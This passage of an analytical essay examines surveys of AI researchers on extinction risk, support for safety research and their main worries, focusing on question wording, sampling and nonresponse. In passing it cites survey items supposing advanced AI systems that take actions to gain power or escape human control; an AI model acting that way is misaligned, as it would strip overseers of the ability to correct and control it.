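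As a group, the 49 researchers gave high-level machine intelligence a 50% chance of existing by 2062 in their first survey and by 2076 in their second. This 14-year shift is not statistically significant, and the result depends on the form of the question. Answers changed noticeably among people who gave probabilities for fixed dates (p = 0.03) but hardly changed among those who gave dates for fixed probabilities (p = 0.86). The evidence that these researchers came to expect slower progress is therefore weak.

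The newly invited researchers gave 2060 as their 50% date, close to the 2058 that Zhang and colleagues calculated from the 2016 data with the same method. Yet they expected 13 of 18 specific achievements sooner than the 2016 respondents had. The date for an AI system writing a *New York Times* bestseller, for example, moved from 2059 to 2034. Evidence of faster progress on particular tasks apparently did little to change the overall forecast at the time. (By December 2024, the AI Impacts forecast had moved to 2042.)

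These results don't show whether individual researchers became more or less worried about danger. Zhang and colleagues combined the re-contacted people with the new respondents in every analysis of the question on long-run effects, so the fall in the median for extremely bad outcomes from 5% to 2% compares two largely different groups.

### Support for more safety research

In the governance paper, 68% of respondents said that AI safety research should be a higher priority than it was at the time. This is probably the survey's most quotable result on risk, but it is easy to misread as evidence that researchers fear extinction.

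GovAI described safety research as work that makes AI systems more reliable, easier to trust and "better at behaving in accordance with the operator's intentions". Its examples included making algorithms understandable to people and making systems reliable when given unfamiliar or deliberately misleading inputs. A researcher could support all of this for everyday reasons, such as wanting self-driving cars to recognise pedestrians in snow, without having thought about extinction. Many machine learning researchers work on such problems, and some may just have wanted more attention for their own field.

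The question was also only about priority "relative to today", not about what should receive less money or attention in exchange. A respondent who thought the field was too small could answer "more" whether they put the chance of extinction at 20% or zero.

Respondents may still have had catastrophic risks in mind despite the 2% median, because a 2% chance of extinction is a good reason to do more safety research. The survey doesn't show how many of the 68% were thinking of extinction and how many were thinking of faulty software.

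The definition also makes it hard to measure how support has changed. In 2016, 47% wanted more priority for safety research, but AI Impacts defined the field more narrowly, as work aimed mainly at minimising risks rather than improving capabilities, and included research on long-term existential risks among its examples. GovAI dropped that restriction and that example after consulting safety researchers. Zhang and colleagues describe the rise to 68% as significant growth but acknowledge that the new definition may explain it.

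Later waves of the AI Impacts survey suggest that high support doesn't depend on GovAI's broad definition. Support was about 70% in 2023, and according to an AI Impacts post quoted on the site DailyAI, the share choosing "much more" was far above its 2016 level. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) gives 72% for December 2024, but this figure and that wave's other results still need checking against the paper.

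The table gives the total number of respondents to each survey, but fewer may have answered this question. The dash means that Portfolio does not give a definition.

| Fieldwork | Survey and source | Respondents | Definition of safety research | Wanted more |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May–June 2016 | AI Impacts (Zhang and colleagues) | 352 | Mainly aimed at minimising risks, existential ones included | 47% |
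| September–October 2019 | GovAI (Zhang and colleagues) | 524 | Making systems robust, trustworthy and faithful to the operator's intentions | 68% |
| October 2023 | AI Impacts (DailyAI) | 2,778 | Mainly aimed at reducing risks | About 70% |
| December 2024 | AI Impacts (Portfolio) | 1,580 | – | 72% |

The last three results differ too little to show a trend, given the changes in sample and definition. They also do not show unanimity. In the 2023 wave, about 30% of researchers did not ask for more AI safety research, although Pillay (2024) wrote in *TIME* that researchers "all agree on the need to prioritize AI safety research".

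Portfolio reports that in the December 2024 results, 46% of respondents saw very powerful AI with badly set goals as a substantial or extreme concern for the next thirty years. If the same people answered this question and the one about safety research, at least 26% wanted more safety research without being that worried about such systems.

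## Broader surveys: what AI researchers say worries them most

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London (UCL) asked researchers, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" They could name any issue, whereas GovAI's respondents rated thirteen issues that GovAI had chosen. About 3% of the answers to the UCL question mentioned existential risk, the team's term for catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI. Misuse, misinformation and lost jobs came up more often.

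Less than six months later, the median respondent to the AI Impacts survey gave a 10% chance of human extinction or similar disempowerment. The two results are compatible, because a person can think extinction fairly likely and still worry more about something else.

The UCL team published its results twice. *Visions, values, voices* (UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation, 2025) covers risk, researchers' values and their views of the public. *What are AI researchers worried about?* (O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues, 2026) analyses the answers on risk in more detail. Both use the same 4,260 responses, so they are not separate evidence.

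### The UCL sample

O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL found no existing list of AI researchers, so they built one from arXiv, a website where researchers post papers, often before peer review. They chose it partly because researchers in companies and the public sector use it. They collected 43,325 articles posted between 1 January 2020 and 23 February 2024 in four categories (AI, machine learning, computer vision and language), and identified 165,226 authors. AI Impacts required a publication at one of six leading venues, whereas UCL required only one preprint. The UCL list therefore included scientists who use AI as a tool in other fields and social scientists who study its effects.

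The team emailed 99,516 randomly selected authors, sent two reminders and offered no payment. Between 20 June and 22 July 2024, 7,595 people started the survey and 5,318 completed it. The team excluded about a fifth of the completed surveys because the respondents had not ticked a consent form. Of the remaining 4,260 respondents, 77% worked in universities or research organisations, and 75% said their job mostly involved AI.

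O'Donovan and colleagues report a response rate of 7.6% for their UCL survey, which counts everyone who started it. Only 5.3% of those invited finished, and 4.3% were included in the analysis. AI Impacts uses the lowest figure when it compares UCL's 4% with its own 15% for 2023, although the 15% includes people who didn't finish. AI Impacts still had a much higher completion rate, at about 14% compared with UCL's 5.3%.

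AI Impacts also criticises UCL for not reporting any effort to reduce or measure nonresponse bias. The 2026 paper does not answer this criticism, beyond acknowledging that people interested in such questions were probably more likely to take part. AI Impacts' objection that UCL's choice of population was not transparent no longer holds, since the paper sets out the categories, dates and numbers.

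### Answers to the open question

Of the 4,260 respondents, 3,718 wrote a reply to the question about their main worry. The team tried sorting the answers with software, found this unhelpful and sorted them by hand. One researcher first divided a tenth of the answers into 65 categories. After discussion, the team settled on 51 categories and assigned each answer to up to three. In *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?*, Karanam describes reading thousands of answers as the primary coder and acknowledges that subjective judgment shaped the categories. The paper doesn't report how often two people coding the same answer agreed.

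The table shows the eight most common categories, followed by the five closest to extinction or loss of control. The figures and descriptions come from O'Donovan and colleagues, though some descriptions are shortened. The percentages for all the categories add up to more than 100 because some answers belonged to more than one category.

| Category | Share of answers | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
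| Malicious use | 10.6% | Intentional harm by criminals or members of the public |
| Misuse | 9.9% | Incorrect or inappropriate use |
| Misinformation | 8.8% | False or misleading content |
| Impact on jobs | 7.1% | Replacement of human labour |
| Public understanding of AI | 5.4% | Misunderstanding by non-experts |
| General societal impacts | 5.2% | Changes to relationships, norms and social structures |
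| Hype | 5.1% | Exaggerated claims about AI |
| Bias | 4.5% | Unfair outcomes from AI systems |
| Alignment and control | 4.0% | Keeping AI in line with human values and under human control |
| Existential risk | 3.4% | Catastrophic or irreversible harm from advanced AI |
| Advanced AI | 2.0% | Development of superintelligent or sentient systems |
| Safety | 1.6% | Unspecified fears that AI is unsafe |
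| Disempowerment | 1.0% | Loss of human agency or meaning through automation |

Existential risk came sixteenth, with about 126 answers. More respondents worried about exaggerated claims about AI than about AI destroying humanity. Of the respondents, 1.4% said nothing worried them, and 1.0% worried that progress might slow down.

The 3.4% leaves out some answers that belong with it. The team counted disempowerment separately, and its example is a respondent who feared that people would lose power as AI systems became more capable and general. This is very close to the outcome in the AI Impacts extinction question. The team's example for the safety category is a warning that AGI is approaching and "we are not ready".

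The five categories at the bottom of the table, which are about advanced AI and control, add up to 12.0%. The paper doesn't report what share of answers mentioned at least one of them, but it must be lower than 12.0% if some answers fell into more than one. Four categories about the use of AI (malicious use, misuse, overuse and uncritical use) add up to 26.8%, and nearly 25% of answers mentioned at least one of those. If the five categories overlapped to a similar degree, about 11% of answers mentioned at least one of them.

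Even 11% is a generous estimate of how many feared a catastrophe. One respondent counted under alignment worried that important decisions made with AI might not serve people's interests, which could describe a flawed system for approving loans. Another, counted under advanced AI, called AGI the most interesting issue, which does not sound like fear. Still, the comparison depends on which categories are grouped. O'Donovan and colleagues report only the result of grouping worries about use, which then outnumber existential risk by about seven to one. Grouping the categories related to existential risk as well reduces the ratio to little more than two to one.

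### Benefits, harms and the inevitability of AGI

The survey also included multiple-choice questions, some copied from surveys of the British public. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% of the researchers said AI has more benefits than risks, 33% said the two are about equal, and 9% said the risks are greater. In a 2023 survey by the UK's Office for National Statistics, 28% of the public thought the risks were greater.

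Respondents who judged the balance favourable may still have seen substantial risk. O'Donovan and colleagues cite another survey, of 2,352 AI scientists, by Luye Bao and colleagues, which had about the same response rate. The largest group in that survey (40.9%) saw both high risks and high benefits.

Tech Brew reports that 77% of the UCL respondents chose misinformation from a list of AI's possible negative effects, 65% chose the use of personal data without consent, 59% cybercrime and 47% less social interaction. The first three were also the British public's top choices. Only about a quarter of researchers thought companies should be free to train AI models on any publicly available text or images. More than 65% wanted companies to be required either to get the creator's explicit permission or to let creators opt out.

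The survey team also asked whether AGI is inevitable. Of the respondents, 51% agreed, 24% disagreed and 25% did neither. The team did not define AGI, and Tech Brew points out that the question did not specify a date. A researcher who expected AGI in 2030 and one who expected it in 2200 could both have agreed.

Researchers who thought AGI inevitable were more likely than those who disagreed to name existential risk or alignment as their main worry (5% compared with 1%), and less likely to name hype (2% compared with 10%). They were also much more likely to say that AI should be developed as quickly as possible. The fear of catastrophe and the enthusiasm for speed may come from different researchers, or some may hold both views.

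### The case that researchers' worries are ordinary

O'Donovan and colleagues conclude that AI researchers think of AI much as people think of other technologies. They borrow the phrase "normal technology" from a 2025 essay by Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. In their account, researchers worry mainly about what people and companies will do with AI and about harms that have already begun, while a few prominent people have filled the public debate with stories of superintelligence and extinction.

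The open question is good evidence for this because it didn't mention extinction or any other harm, so its wording didn't steer respondents towards an answer. By mid-2024, extinction risk was prominent in the media and in policy debates, and people who work on AI had surely heard of it, but almost 97% of respondents didn't mention it. One person whose answer the team classed as malicious use wrote that they were worried about people using much "more stupid" AI for their own benefit, and explicitly not about a superintelligent machine going rogue.

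O'Donovan and colleagues argue that the AI Impacts survey, by contrast, treats researchers as forecasters. The survey asks them for the probability of an event that nobody has observed, and AI Impacts chooses the event. O'Donovan's team says the resulting number gives little information about how uncertain researchers are or how they would describe the risks themselves.

Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes another critic, Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), who declined an invitation to the 2023 AI Impacts survey after reading the questions. He thought many of them were written from the perspective of people who already feared extinction. If others refused for the same reason, the results would make researchers look more worried than they are, though AI Impacts believes such refusals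 were few.

O'Donovan and colleagues therefore recommend that policymakers and researchers work together on the harms that already concern both researchers and the public, rather than speculate about future ones. The overlap in the two groups' main concerns supports their case because it suggests that ordinary people's worries do not come from ignorance of the technology.

### How someone can fear extinction and name something else

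The question asked for only one worry, so an answer shows which worry came first but not how likely the respondent thinks the others are. A researcher who thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will eventually destroy humanity may well name faked videos if they are disrupting an election that year, because that harm is already happening, while extinction is uncertain and perhaps decades away.

In UCL's results, misinformation was the main worry in only 8.8% of answers to the open question, but 77% of respondents chose it from the list of negative effects. The open answers alone would have greatly understated how many researchers were concerned about it. The 3.4% figure for extinction is likewise only a lower limit on the share who are concerned, and the true share could be slightly or much higher.

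Other surveys suggest that concern is much higher. In December 2024, 51% of AI Impacts respondents gave extinction or similar disempowerment at least a 10% chance, and 46% called powerful AI with badly set goals a substantial or extreme concern. UCL's survey drew on a different, broader population. But that could explain the whole gap only if researchers who post preprints held completely different opinions from those who publish at major conferences, and many people do both.

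A defender of the UCL interpretation could reply that someone who really believed there was a 10% chance of everyone dying would surely mention it first, since it is far worse than almost anything else on the list. Many of the probabilities that researchers give AI Impacts may therefore not be firm beliefs. The best evidence for this comes from AI Impacts' own 2023 survey. Respondents who said they had thought "a little" or "very little" about the social effects of machines smarter than people still gave a median probability of 5%, the same as the whole sample.

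As AI Impacts points out, this result shows that the 5% was not due to people with a strong interest in the subject. It also means that many of the probabilities came from people who had barely considered the question before. Such people can answer 5% when asked but never raise the subject themselves, which would explain both surveys' results.

The UCL survey therefore supports the claim that extinction is not the main worry of most AI researchers, but not the stronger suggestion in the full title of Karanam's article that researchers are not concerned about the existential threat. Karanam herself writes that the 3% "doesn't tell the full story", partly because a larger group worried about control or alignment. She also takes the results as a sign that the language of existential risk has spread from a niche in Silicon Valley to the mainstream.

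The survey also gives little information about how severe respondents thought the other dangers were. Karanam notes that few of those who mentioned misuse said who would misuse AI or with what consequences. "Bad actors" might mean people running scams or people building biological weapons. Some of the 10.6% who named malicious use may have had mass deaths in mind, without expecting AI to act on its own.

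### The AAAI and Pew surveys

Two other surveys from this period also reached beyond researchers who publish at leading conferences, but they contain less about severe risk. The AAAI, the main professional society for AI researchers in the United States, surveyed its community for a report by a panel of 24 experienced researchers, who worked from summer 2024 to spring 2025. The survey had 475 respondents (AAAI, 2025). About 20% were students, 67% gave academia as their main affiliation and 53% were from North America.

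O'Donovan and colleagues cite two of its results on AGI. In the first, 76% of respondents thought it "unlikely" or "very unlikely" that scaling up current approaches would produce AGI. In the second, respondents were given a choice, and 77% prioritized designing systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit over pursuing AGI directly.

Neither result measures how much researchers fear catastrophe. A researcher can doubt that larger versions of current models will lead to AGI and still expect AGI soon by another route. The 77% who preferred systems with acceptable risks could include enthusiasts for AGI, since they would also want its risks to be acceptable. Their answer shows that they didn't want to pursue AGI regardless of risk, but not how large they thought the risk was.

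These percentages may also be based on far fewer than 475 people. Respondents chose which topics to answer questions on, and only slightly more than 55%, or about 260 people, chose reasoning. If a similar share chose AGI, the 76% represents about 200 people, who may have had a particular interest in the subject.

In April 2025, the Pew Research Center published a comparison of the views of the US public and 1,013 people it described as AI experts. According to O'Donovan and colleagues' summary, both groups wanted more regulation, although the experts were more optimistic about AI. Like the high support for safety research in GovAI's survey, this doesn't necessarily reflect fear of extinction. An expert could want stricter rules because of concerns about privacy or discrimination.

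### The Cybernews survey of October 2026

Cybernews asked more directly about severe risk in its online survey of 1–9 October 2026, but only 103 people took part. According to Playtech, 30.4% of respondents found it very plausible that an AI system that can improve itself would be a major risk to humanity within five years, 33.3% found it somewhat plausible, and 7.8% found it not at all plausible.

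The first two groups make up 63.7% of the 102 respondents. The three percentages correspond to 31, 34 and 8 people, so each respondent counts for about one percentage point. If the respondents were a random sample of AI researchers, the 63.7% would have a margin of error of about nine points, and the true share would probably be between 54% and 73%. For the 30.4%, the range would be 21% to 39%.

Those ranges are too narrow because they account only for chance. Playtech reports who qualified but not how Cybernews recruited people or how many declined. The respondents included specialists in AI alignment, the study of how to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend. In a sample this small, a few too many of them would noticeably change the result. The survey also took place while warnings from current and former employees of AI companies were in the news, which may have made worried researchers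 more willing to respond.

The question is vague. A "major risk to humanity" need not mean extinction, and "somewhat plausible" is as open to interpretation as "plausible" was in the 2022 survey of NLP researchers. It is also unclear whether respondents were supposed to assume that a self-improving system would exist. About 26% thought one already existed and 21% expected one within two years, but 35% thought it would take between three and 25 years. Someone in the last group might have called the risk implausible only because they expected the technology to arrive later.

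The survey is more useful for comparing answers from the same people. Cybernews also asked respondents to name the biggest risk of the next ten years. Misuse by people, such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and disinformation, came first with 37.9%. Another 28.2% chose effects on society, such as concentrated power and economic disruption, and only 20.4%, or 21 people, chose misaligned AI. Since 65 people found a major risk from self-improving AI at least somewhat plausible, at least 44 of them must have chosen something other than misalignment. Some may have been thinking of criminals using self-improving AI, but the answers show that the same group can rank loss of control low and still take a severe risk from advanced AI seriously.

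Of the respondents, 22.3% said AGI already existed, and 52.4% thought it would take a fundamental breakthrough. The 52.4% is the most recent figure to compare with the AAAI's 76%, but the lower figure doesn't show that confidence in current methods has grown. Cybernews asked different people a different question, and another 26.2% said only that current methods might be enough.

More respondents were optimistic than pessimistic about AI's long-term effect on humanity. Of those surveyed, 48.5% expected it to be very good or fairly good, 19.4% somewhat negative, and 9.7% extremely negative. Even so, just under 55% wanted development of the most advanced systems to slow down (39.2%) or pause temporarily (15.7%).

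*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) apparently describes the same survey, reporting that more than half of researchers favour slowing or stopping frontier development. Sandle takes this as a sign that unease has spread beyond a small group of safety campaigners. The survey can't show such a change because it has no earlier wave to compare with. In December 2024, 34% of AI Impacts respondents favoured a slower pace, but that figure can't be used as a baseline because they answered a different question that did not offer a pause.

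## How the wording of the question changes the answer

In 2022, 36% of the NLP researchers who took a side called an AI catastrophe plausible. In 2023, the median respondent to AI Impacts' survey gave human extinction or similar disempowerment a 5% chance (10% in December 2024). In 2024, about 3% of the answers to UCL's open question mentioned existential risk. One group of researchers could produce all three figures without anyone changing their mind, because the percentages measure different things. The 36% and the 3% are shares of people or their answers, while the 5% is the median respondent's estimate of a probability.

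### Four types of question

A plausibility question divides people into those who accept a statement and those who reject it. The answers can show that an idea has support beyond a small group, even among people who would struggle to estimate its probability. But respondents decide for themselves how likely something must be to count as plausible, so nobody can convert the answers into a probability.

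Respondents answer an extinction question with a probability, and 5% is supposed to mean the same thing to all of them. Their answers also show how widely opinions vary, which a count of people who agree with a statement can't show. They don't show how firmly people hold their numbers. When people are asked for their top concern, their answers show what they put first but almost nothing about what they put second.

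One weakness of importance ratings is that a respondent can call everything important. In 2023, AI Impacts asked 1,345 researchers how much concern each of eleven scenarios deserved over the next thirty years. Grace and colleagues report that 86% chose "substantial" or "extreme" for the spread of false information and 73% did for AI that helps dangerous groups make tools such as engineered viruses. A scenario can earn a high rating by being likely, disastrous or both, and the team says its results can't separate these. Deepfakes already exist, while an engineered pandemic may never happen but could kill millions, so the higher rating for false information doesn't mean researchers think it would do more damage.

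Answers also depend on what respondents are asked to rate. In the same survey, AI Impacts summarised an argument by the computer scientist Stuart Russell that an advanced AI system may follow its instructions to the letter and still produce a result nobody wanted. It then asked three questions about this problem. Some 54% of respondents called it very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% thought it harder than other problems in AI. But respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. Citing only the first or only the last of these answers could give opposite impressions of whether researchers are alarmed.

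### One hundred invented researchers

Suppose 100 researchers estimate the probability that AI causes human extinction. Thirty say 1%, 25 say 5%, 20 say 10%, 15 say 25% and 10 say 60%. The median is 5%, because the 50th and 51st answers are both 5%, and the mean is 13.3%.

Someone then asks the same people whether extinction is plausible. The number who agree is 45 if they all take "plausible" to mean a chance of at least 10%, 25 if they take it to mean at least 25%, and 10 if they take it to mean more than half. In reality, their definitions would differ. If everyone who put the chance at 25% or above agreed, along with 11 of the 20 people who put it at 10%, the result would be 36%.

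These estimates don't determine how many people would name extinction as their top concern. All ten of the people at 60% might name it, or only three might, if the other seven are more troubled by something that is already hurting people. Someone at 1% might name it too, if they think even a small chance of everyone dying outweighs any ordinary harm. So the same hundred people could produce 36%, 5% and 3% without contradicting themselves.

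The example shows only that the figures are compatible. The real surveys had different respondents, and the NLP statement included outcomes less severe than extinction.

### The versions of the extinction question

When two surveys get different results, both the respondents and the wording usually differ, as they did in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, and no calculation can separate the two effects. AI Impacts avoided this problem within its own survey by randomly assigning versions of its extinction question to respondents.

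The table gives the October 2023 results reported by Grace and colleagues. The last row covers the separate question about long-run outcomes, which nearly all respondents received.

| What respondents gave a probability for | Respondents | Median | Mean | Gave at least 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing extinction or similar disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% | 47% |
| Human inability to control advanced AI causing the same | 661 | 10% | 19.4% | 51% |
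| Future AI advances causing the same within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% | 41% |
| An extremely bad outcome, "e.g. human extinction", assuming high-level machine intelligence exists | 2,704 | 5% | 9% | 38% |

The median in the second row is twice the median in the first, even though the second probability should never be higher. If humanity dies out because people can't control AI, then AI advances have caused its extinction. The medians exaggerate the difference, because the share giving at least 10% rose by only about four percentage points, which was enough to take it past half. But the means also differ, by 3.2 points, and with groups of this size, chance alone would produce such a gap less than 1% of the time. The smaller 2022 survey showed the same pattern.

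No respondent saw more than one of the three versions, so no individual was inconsistent. Mentioning a cause may have made the outcome easier to imagine. Psychologists have found that people can judge a detailed story more likely than the general event that includes it. Some respondents may also have taken the question to be about what would happen if people could not control advanced AI.

The 100-year limit made little difference. The mean was 1.8 points lower than for the general version, which could be due to chance. Perhaps respondents thought most of the danger would come within a century, or paid little attention to the limit.

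### How bad, and by when

Surveys also differ in the size of the disaster they describe. AI Impacts asked about extinction or permanent disempowerment, while Michael and colleagues asked about a catastrophe at least as bad as all-out nuclear war. Another panel was asked about a disaster causing at least one million deaths or 100 billion dollars of damage. A single severe hurricane can cause that much damage, so a respondent could think a disaster of that size very likely and extinction almost impossible.

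The thresholds can't be neatly ranked by severity. If AI systems permanently took control from humanity without killing anyone, that would meet AI Impacts' threshold but not one based on deaths.

In a tournament held between June and October 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) asked the same people about disasters of different severity. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes how specialists and superforecasters spent four months explaining their estimates to one another, with little effect on either group's views. Ezra Karger, FRI's research director, gave the main results in an interview, *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024). Specialists put the chance of human extinction by 2100, from any cause, at 6%, and superforecasters put it at 1%. For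 the death of at least 10% of the world's population within a five-year period, the figures rose to 20% and 9%.

The lower threshold therefore raised both estimates and also changed how far apart the groups seemed to be. On extinction, the specialists' figure was six times that of the superforecasters, but on mass death it was only about twice as high. (For extinction caused by AI, Grace and colleagues cite medians of 3% for AI experts and 0.38% for superforecasters. At one point in the interview Karger gives 6% and 1% for AI, but those match the figures for all causes.)

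A later FRI project showed how much a question's deadline can affect the answers. It brought together 22 people, some concerned about AI and some sceptical, and much of their disagreement was about when AI would become dangerous rather than whether it would. The concerned group put the risk of AI-caused extinction by 2100 at 25%, and the sceptics put it at 0.1%. When FRI asked about the next 1,000 years and a wider set of outcomes, which included the loss of at least half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the concerned group said 40% and the sceptics said 30%.

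This makes the general AI Impacts question hard to interpret, because it has no deadline. Two researchers could both answer 10%, one thinking that a disaster would come around 2040 and the other around 2700, though they would probably want very different policies now. They should give different answers to the 100-year version, but its results were so similar to the general version's that either few researchers resemble FRI's sceptics or many ignored the time limit.

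### Odds in place of percentages

FRI also surveyed 912 college graduates, whose median answers differed by a factor of several hundred thousand depending on the form of the question. When asked for percentages, the graduates gave median probabilities of 5% for human extinction by 2100 and 2% for extinction caused by AI. In a follow-up survey, people from the same sample instead filled in the X in a "1-in-X chance". Their median answers were 1 in 15 million for extinction from any cause and 1 in 30 million for extinction caused by AI. In the comments on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, FRI's post about the tournament, some readers asked whether the familiar estimates from experts were also a product of the format.

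The second answer for AI is 600,000 times smaller than the first. If the graduates had a settled opinion about the risk, at least one of the two methods measured it very badly. More likely, they had no number in mind and based their answers on cues in the question.

FRI also showed the graduates ten examples of probabilities before they answered in odds, so the experiment does not show that odds alone caused the drop. The examples included a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), death by lightning at some point in a person's life (1 in 300,000) and a newborn baby growing up to be US president (1 in 10 million). Anyone who thinks AI is less likely to destroy humanity than a given baby is to become president will then give odds below 1 in 10 million, but might have written 1% if asked for a percentage without any examples.

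Other research on number formats gives some reason to suspect that the examples, and not only the odds format, lowered the answers. *Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (2023) reports that people generally see a risk stated as "5%" as smaller than the same risk stated as "1 in 20". If this also applies when people make their own estimates, odds would make a danger feel larger and might lead them to give lower answers, but hardly by a factor of 600,000. It may not apply at all, since judging a number is different from producing one. Percentages could also have raised the first set of answers, because most percentages people see in daily life are between 1 and 99. To separate the effect of the examples from that of the format, FRI would have to show the same examples as percentages or ask for odds without examples.

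It is unknown whether AI researchers would react the same way. Grace and colleagues accept that a similar effect might apply to their respondents, but they expect expertise and quantitative training to reduce it. They add that people who had thought more about AI risks, and so had more practice with unlikely events, gave higher probabilities to extremely bad outcomes. This is weak reassurance, since those people may have thought more about AI risks because they were already worried.

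AI researchers' forecasts of AI progress change with the wording of the question, despite their training. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the paper on the first AI Impacts wave, found that respondents gave different answers to logically equivalent questions about timing. In the 2023 wave, those who gave probabilities for fixed years put a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence 34 years away, while those who gave years for fixed probabilities put it 17 years away. The gap was even wider between questions about automating all tasks, which gave a 50% date of 2047, and questions about automating all occupations, which gave 2116, although a machine that can do every task should be able to do every job.

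These gaps are large, but much smaller than a factor of 600,000. The effect on the median and mean also depends on whose answers the format changes. Suppose the 30 invented researchers who answered 1% meant one in a million and wrote 1% because it was the smallest number that came to mind. Correcting their answers would leave the median at 5% and lower the mean only from 13.3% to 13.0%. To lower the median, the format would also have to affect people who answered 5% or 10%, and they had already passed over smaller whole numbers.

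Karger says that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains", so the exact number in any extinction estimate deserves little trust. Comparisons between groups or years are more reliable if everyone answered in the same format, since the format would probably shift most answers in the same direction.

### Does the survey presuppose the danger?

Thomas Dietterich declined to take the AI Impacts survey because of its tone, and he also objected to how it framed the subject. According to Scientific American, he pointed out that some questions told respondents to assume high-level machine intelligence will eventually exist, which not every AI researcher believes. He said almost any answer to such questions could support alarming conclusions. He also thought the survey focused on how much people should worry, when they should be analysing each risk carefully and setting policy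 to reduce it.

Tim van Erven, a machine learning researcher at the University of Amsterdam, took part in the survey and later regretted it. He complained that it encouraged speculation about extinction without specifying how it would happen, what the AI would be able to do, or when.

Grace replied that it is important to know whether most AI researchers consider existential risk a concern, and that at least one survey should ask. That is a good reason to ask about extinction, but it doesn't answer the complaint about assumptions. (Critics also point to AI Impacts' funding from organisations linked to effective altruism, a movement that treats AI as a major threat to humanity. Grace answered that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting extinction.)

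Dietterich's objection applies to only some of the survey's questions. None of the three versions of the extinction question requires respondents to assume anything, so a researcher who thinks that such machines will never exist can answer 0%. The assumption he describes appears elsewhere in the survey, for example in questions about how fast technology would advance once such machines exist. In the table, only the question about long-run outcomes contains it, and the answers to that question are conditional on it. If a respondent thinks there is a 50% chance of such machines, and a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome if they exist, the respondent's estimate of the overall risk from them is 5%, and quoting the 10% without the condition would double it.

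The assumption did not produce more alarming answers about extinction. The question about long-run outcomes, which included it, had the lowest mean in the table, 9%, compared with 14.4% to 19.4% for the three versions without it. But that question also listed good and neutral outcomes and made respondents divide 100% among all five, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the assumption. Seeing the alternatives may have lowered respondents' estimates of the worst outcome.

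If so, the comparison supports a broader form of Dietterich's objection. An extinction question that mentions no other outcome may draw higher answers from people already inclined to worry. The median was 5% for both the outcomes question and the general extinction question. The difference is in the higher answers, which raise the mean.

The objection is strongest for the questions that presented an argument before asking for an opinion. Respondents rated the importance of the alignment problem after reading Russell's case for it but no case against it. AI Impacts did the same with the theory of an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems that do research rapidly speed up technological progress. The median respondent gave that argument about an even chance of being broadly correct. Showing half the respondents a counterargument would reveal how much the one-sided presentation affected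 their answers.

The results give less support to Van Erven's complaint about vagueness. Respondents gave higher estimates when the extinction question named a cause, human inability to control AI, than when it was general. But even that version is far from a detailed scenario, and a fuller description might have made people more sceptical.

The survey also did not push respondents towards alarm on every subject. When AI Impacts asked 671 respondents how far people's concerns about future AI risks come from misunderstandings of AI research, 55% said "to a large extent" or "almost entirely". Respondents also judged how likely it was that some advanced AI systems would have each of eleven traits by 2043. Taking actions to gain power, which is central to a prominent argument for extinction-level danger, was the only trait with a median below an even chance.

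Some changes in wording had no visible effect. In 2023, AI Impacts gave half of the respondents to its question on AI safety research an extra example, about reducing bias in AI models. The two groups' answers were almost identical (p = 0.56). The extra example should have raised support if many researchers had been put off by a definition that seemed to be about distant catastrophes.

Dietterich also doubts that most respondents do a careful risk analysis, and they don't have to justify their numbers. Even perfect wording would not resolve this complaint. Grace and colleagues concede much of it. They describe their respondents as experts in AI, not in forecasting, and treat the large effects of wording as evidence against the accuracy of the forecasts. They still consider AI researchers among the people best placed to make an educated guess. Dietterich would rather fund research that assesses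 each risk and benefit in turn.

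## Who answers, and who is missing

Better wording improves only the answers of people who take part, and most eligible researchers did not take part in these surveys. Their absence can distort a result by far more than the margin of error that pollsters usually report. The 2022 survey of NLP researchers allows a comparison of the two, because its organisers worked out how many people were eligible.

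### Two ranges around the 36%

Among the 327 qualifying respondents, 36% of those who took a side thought an AI catastrophe was plausible. Even if all 327 had taken a side and were a random sample of the field, the sample could still include too many or too few worried people by chance. The margin of error measures how far off the 36% is likely to be from chance alone.

The standard error is √(0.36 × 0.64 ÷ 327) ≈ 0.027, or 2.7 percentage points, where 0.36 is the share who agreed, 0.64 is the share who disagreed and 327 is the number of respondents. In about 95 of every 100 random samples, the survey result lies within 1.96 standard errors of the true share. Here that is 5.2 points, so the true share would probably be between 31% and 41%.

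But the 327 were volunteers. Michael and colleagues counted 6,323 eligible researchers, so 5,996 of them, or 95%, gave no usable answer. About 118 respondents agreed with the statement (36% of 327). If none of the 5,996 would have agreed, the share for the whole field is 118 out of 6,323, or 1.9%. If all of them would have agreed, it is 6,114 out of 6,323, or 96.7%. Without any assumption about the people who didn't answer, the true share could therefore be anywhere from about 2% to 97%. (If a fifth of the 327 took no side, none of these figures changes by as much as a point.)

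The wide range shows which values are possible given the data, but not which of them are likely. It isn't credible that the 5,996 researchers who didn't answer all hold the same opinion when the 327 who did split roughly one to two. But ruling out 20% or 55% requires an assumption about those who didn't answer, such as that they resemble those who did, and that assumption has to come from outside the survey.

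Nonresponse error equals the share of people who didn't respond multiplied by the gap in opinion between them and the respondents. If agreement were ten percentage points lower among the 5,996 nonrespondents than among the 327 respondents, the survey would overstate overall agreement by 9.5 points.

Having more respondents reduces the margin of error but doesn't necessarily narrow the range of results possible if everyone invited had answered. In 2023, 1,321 people answered the general AI Impacts question about extinction, and 47% of them put the chance at 10% or more. The margin of error on that figure is only 2.7 points, about half that of the NLP survey. But the response rate was 15%, so the share among everyone invited could be anywhere from about 7% to 92%.

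### Reweighting the NLP respondents

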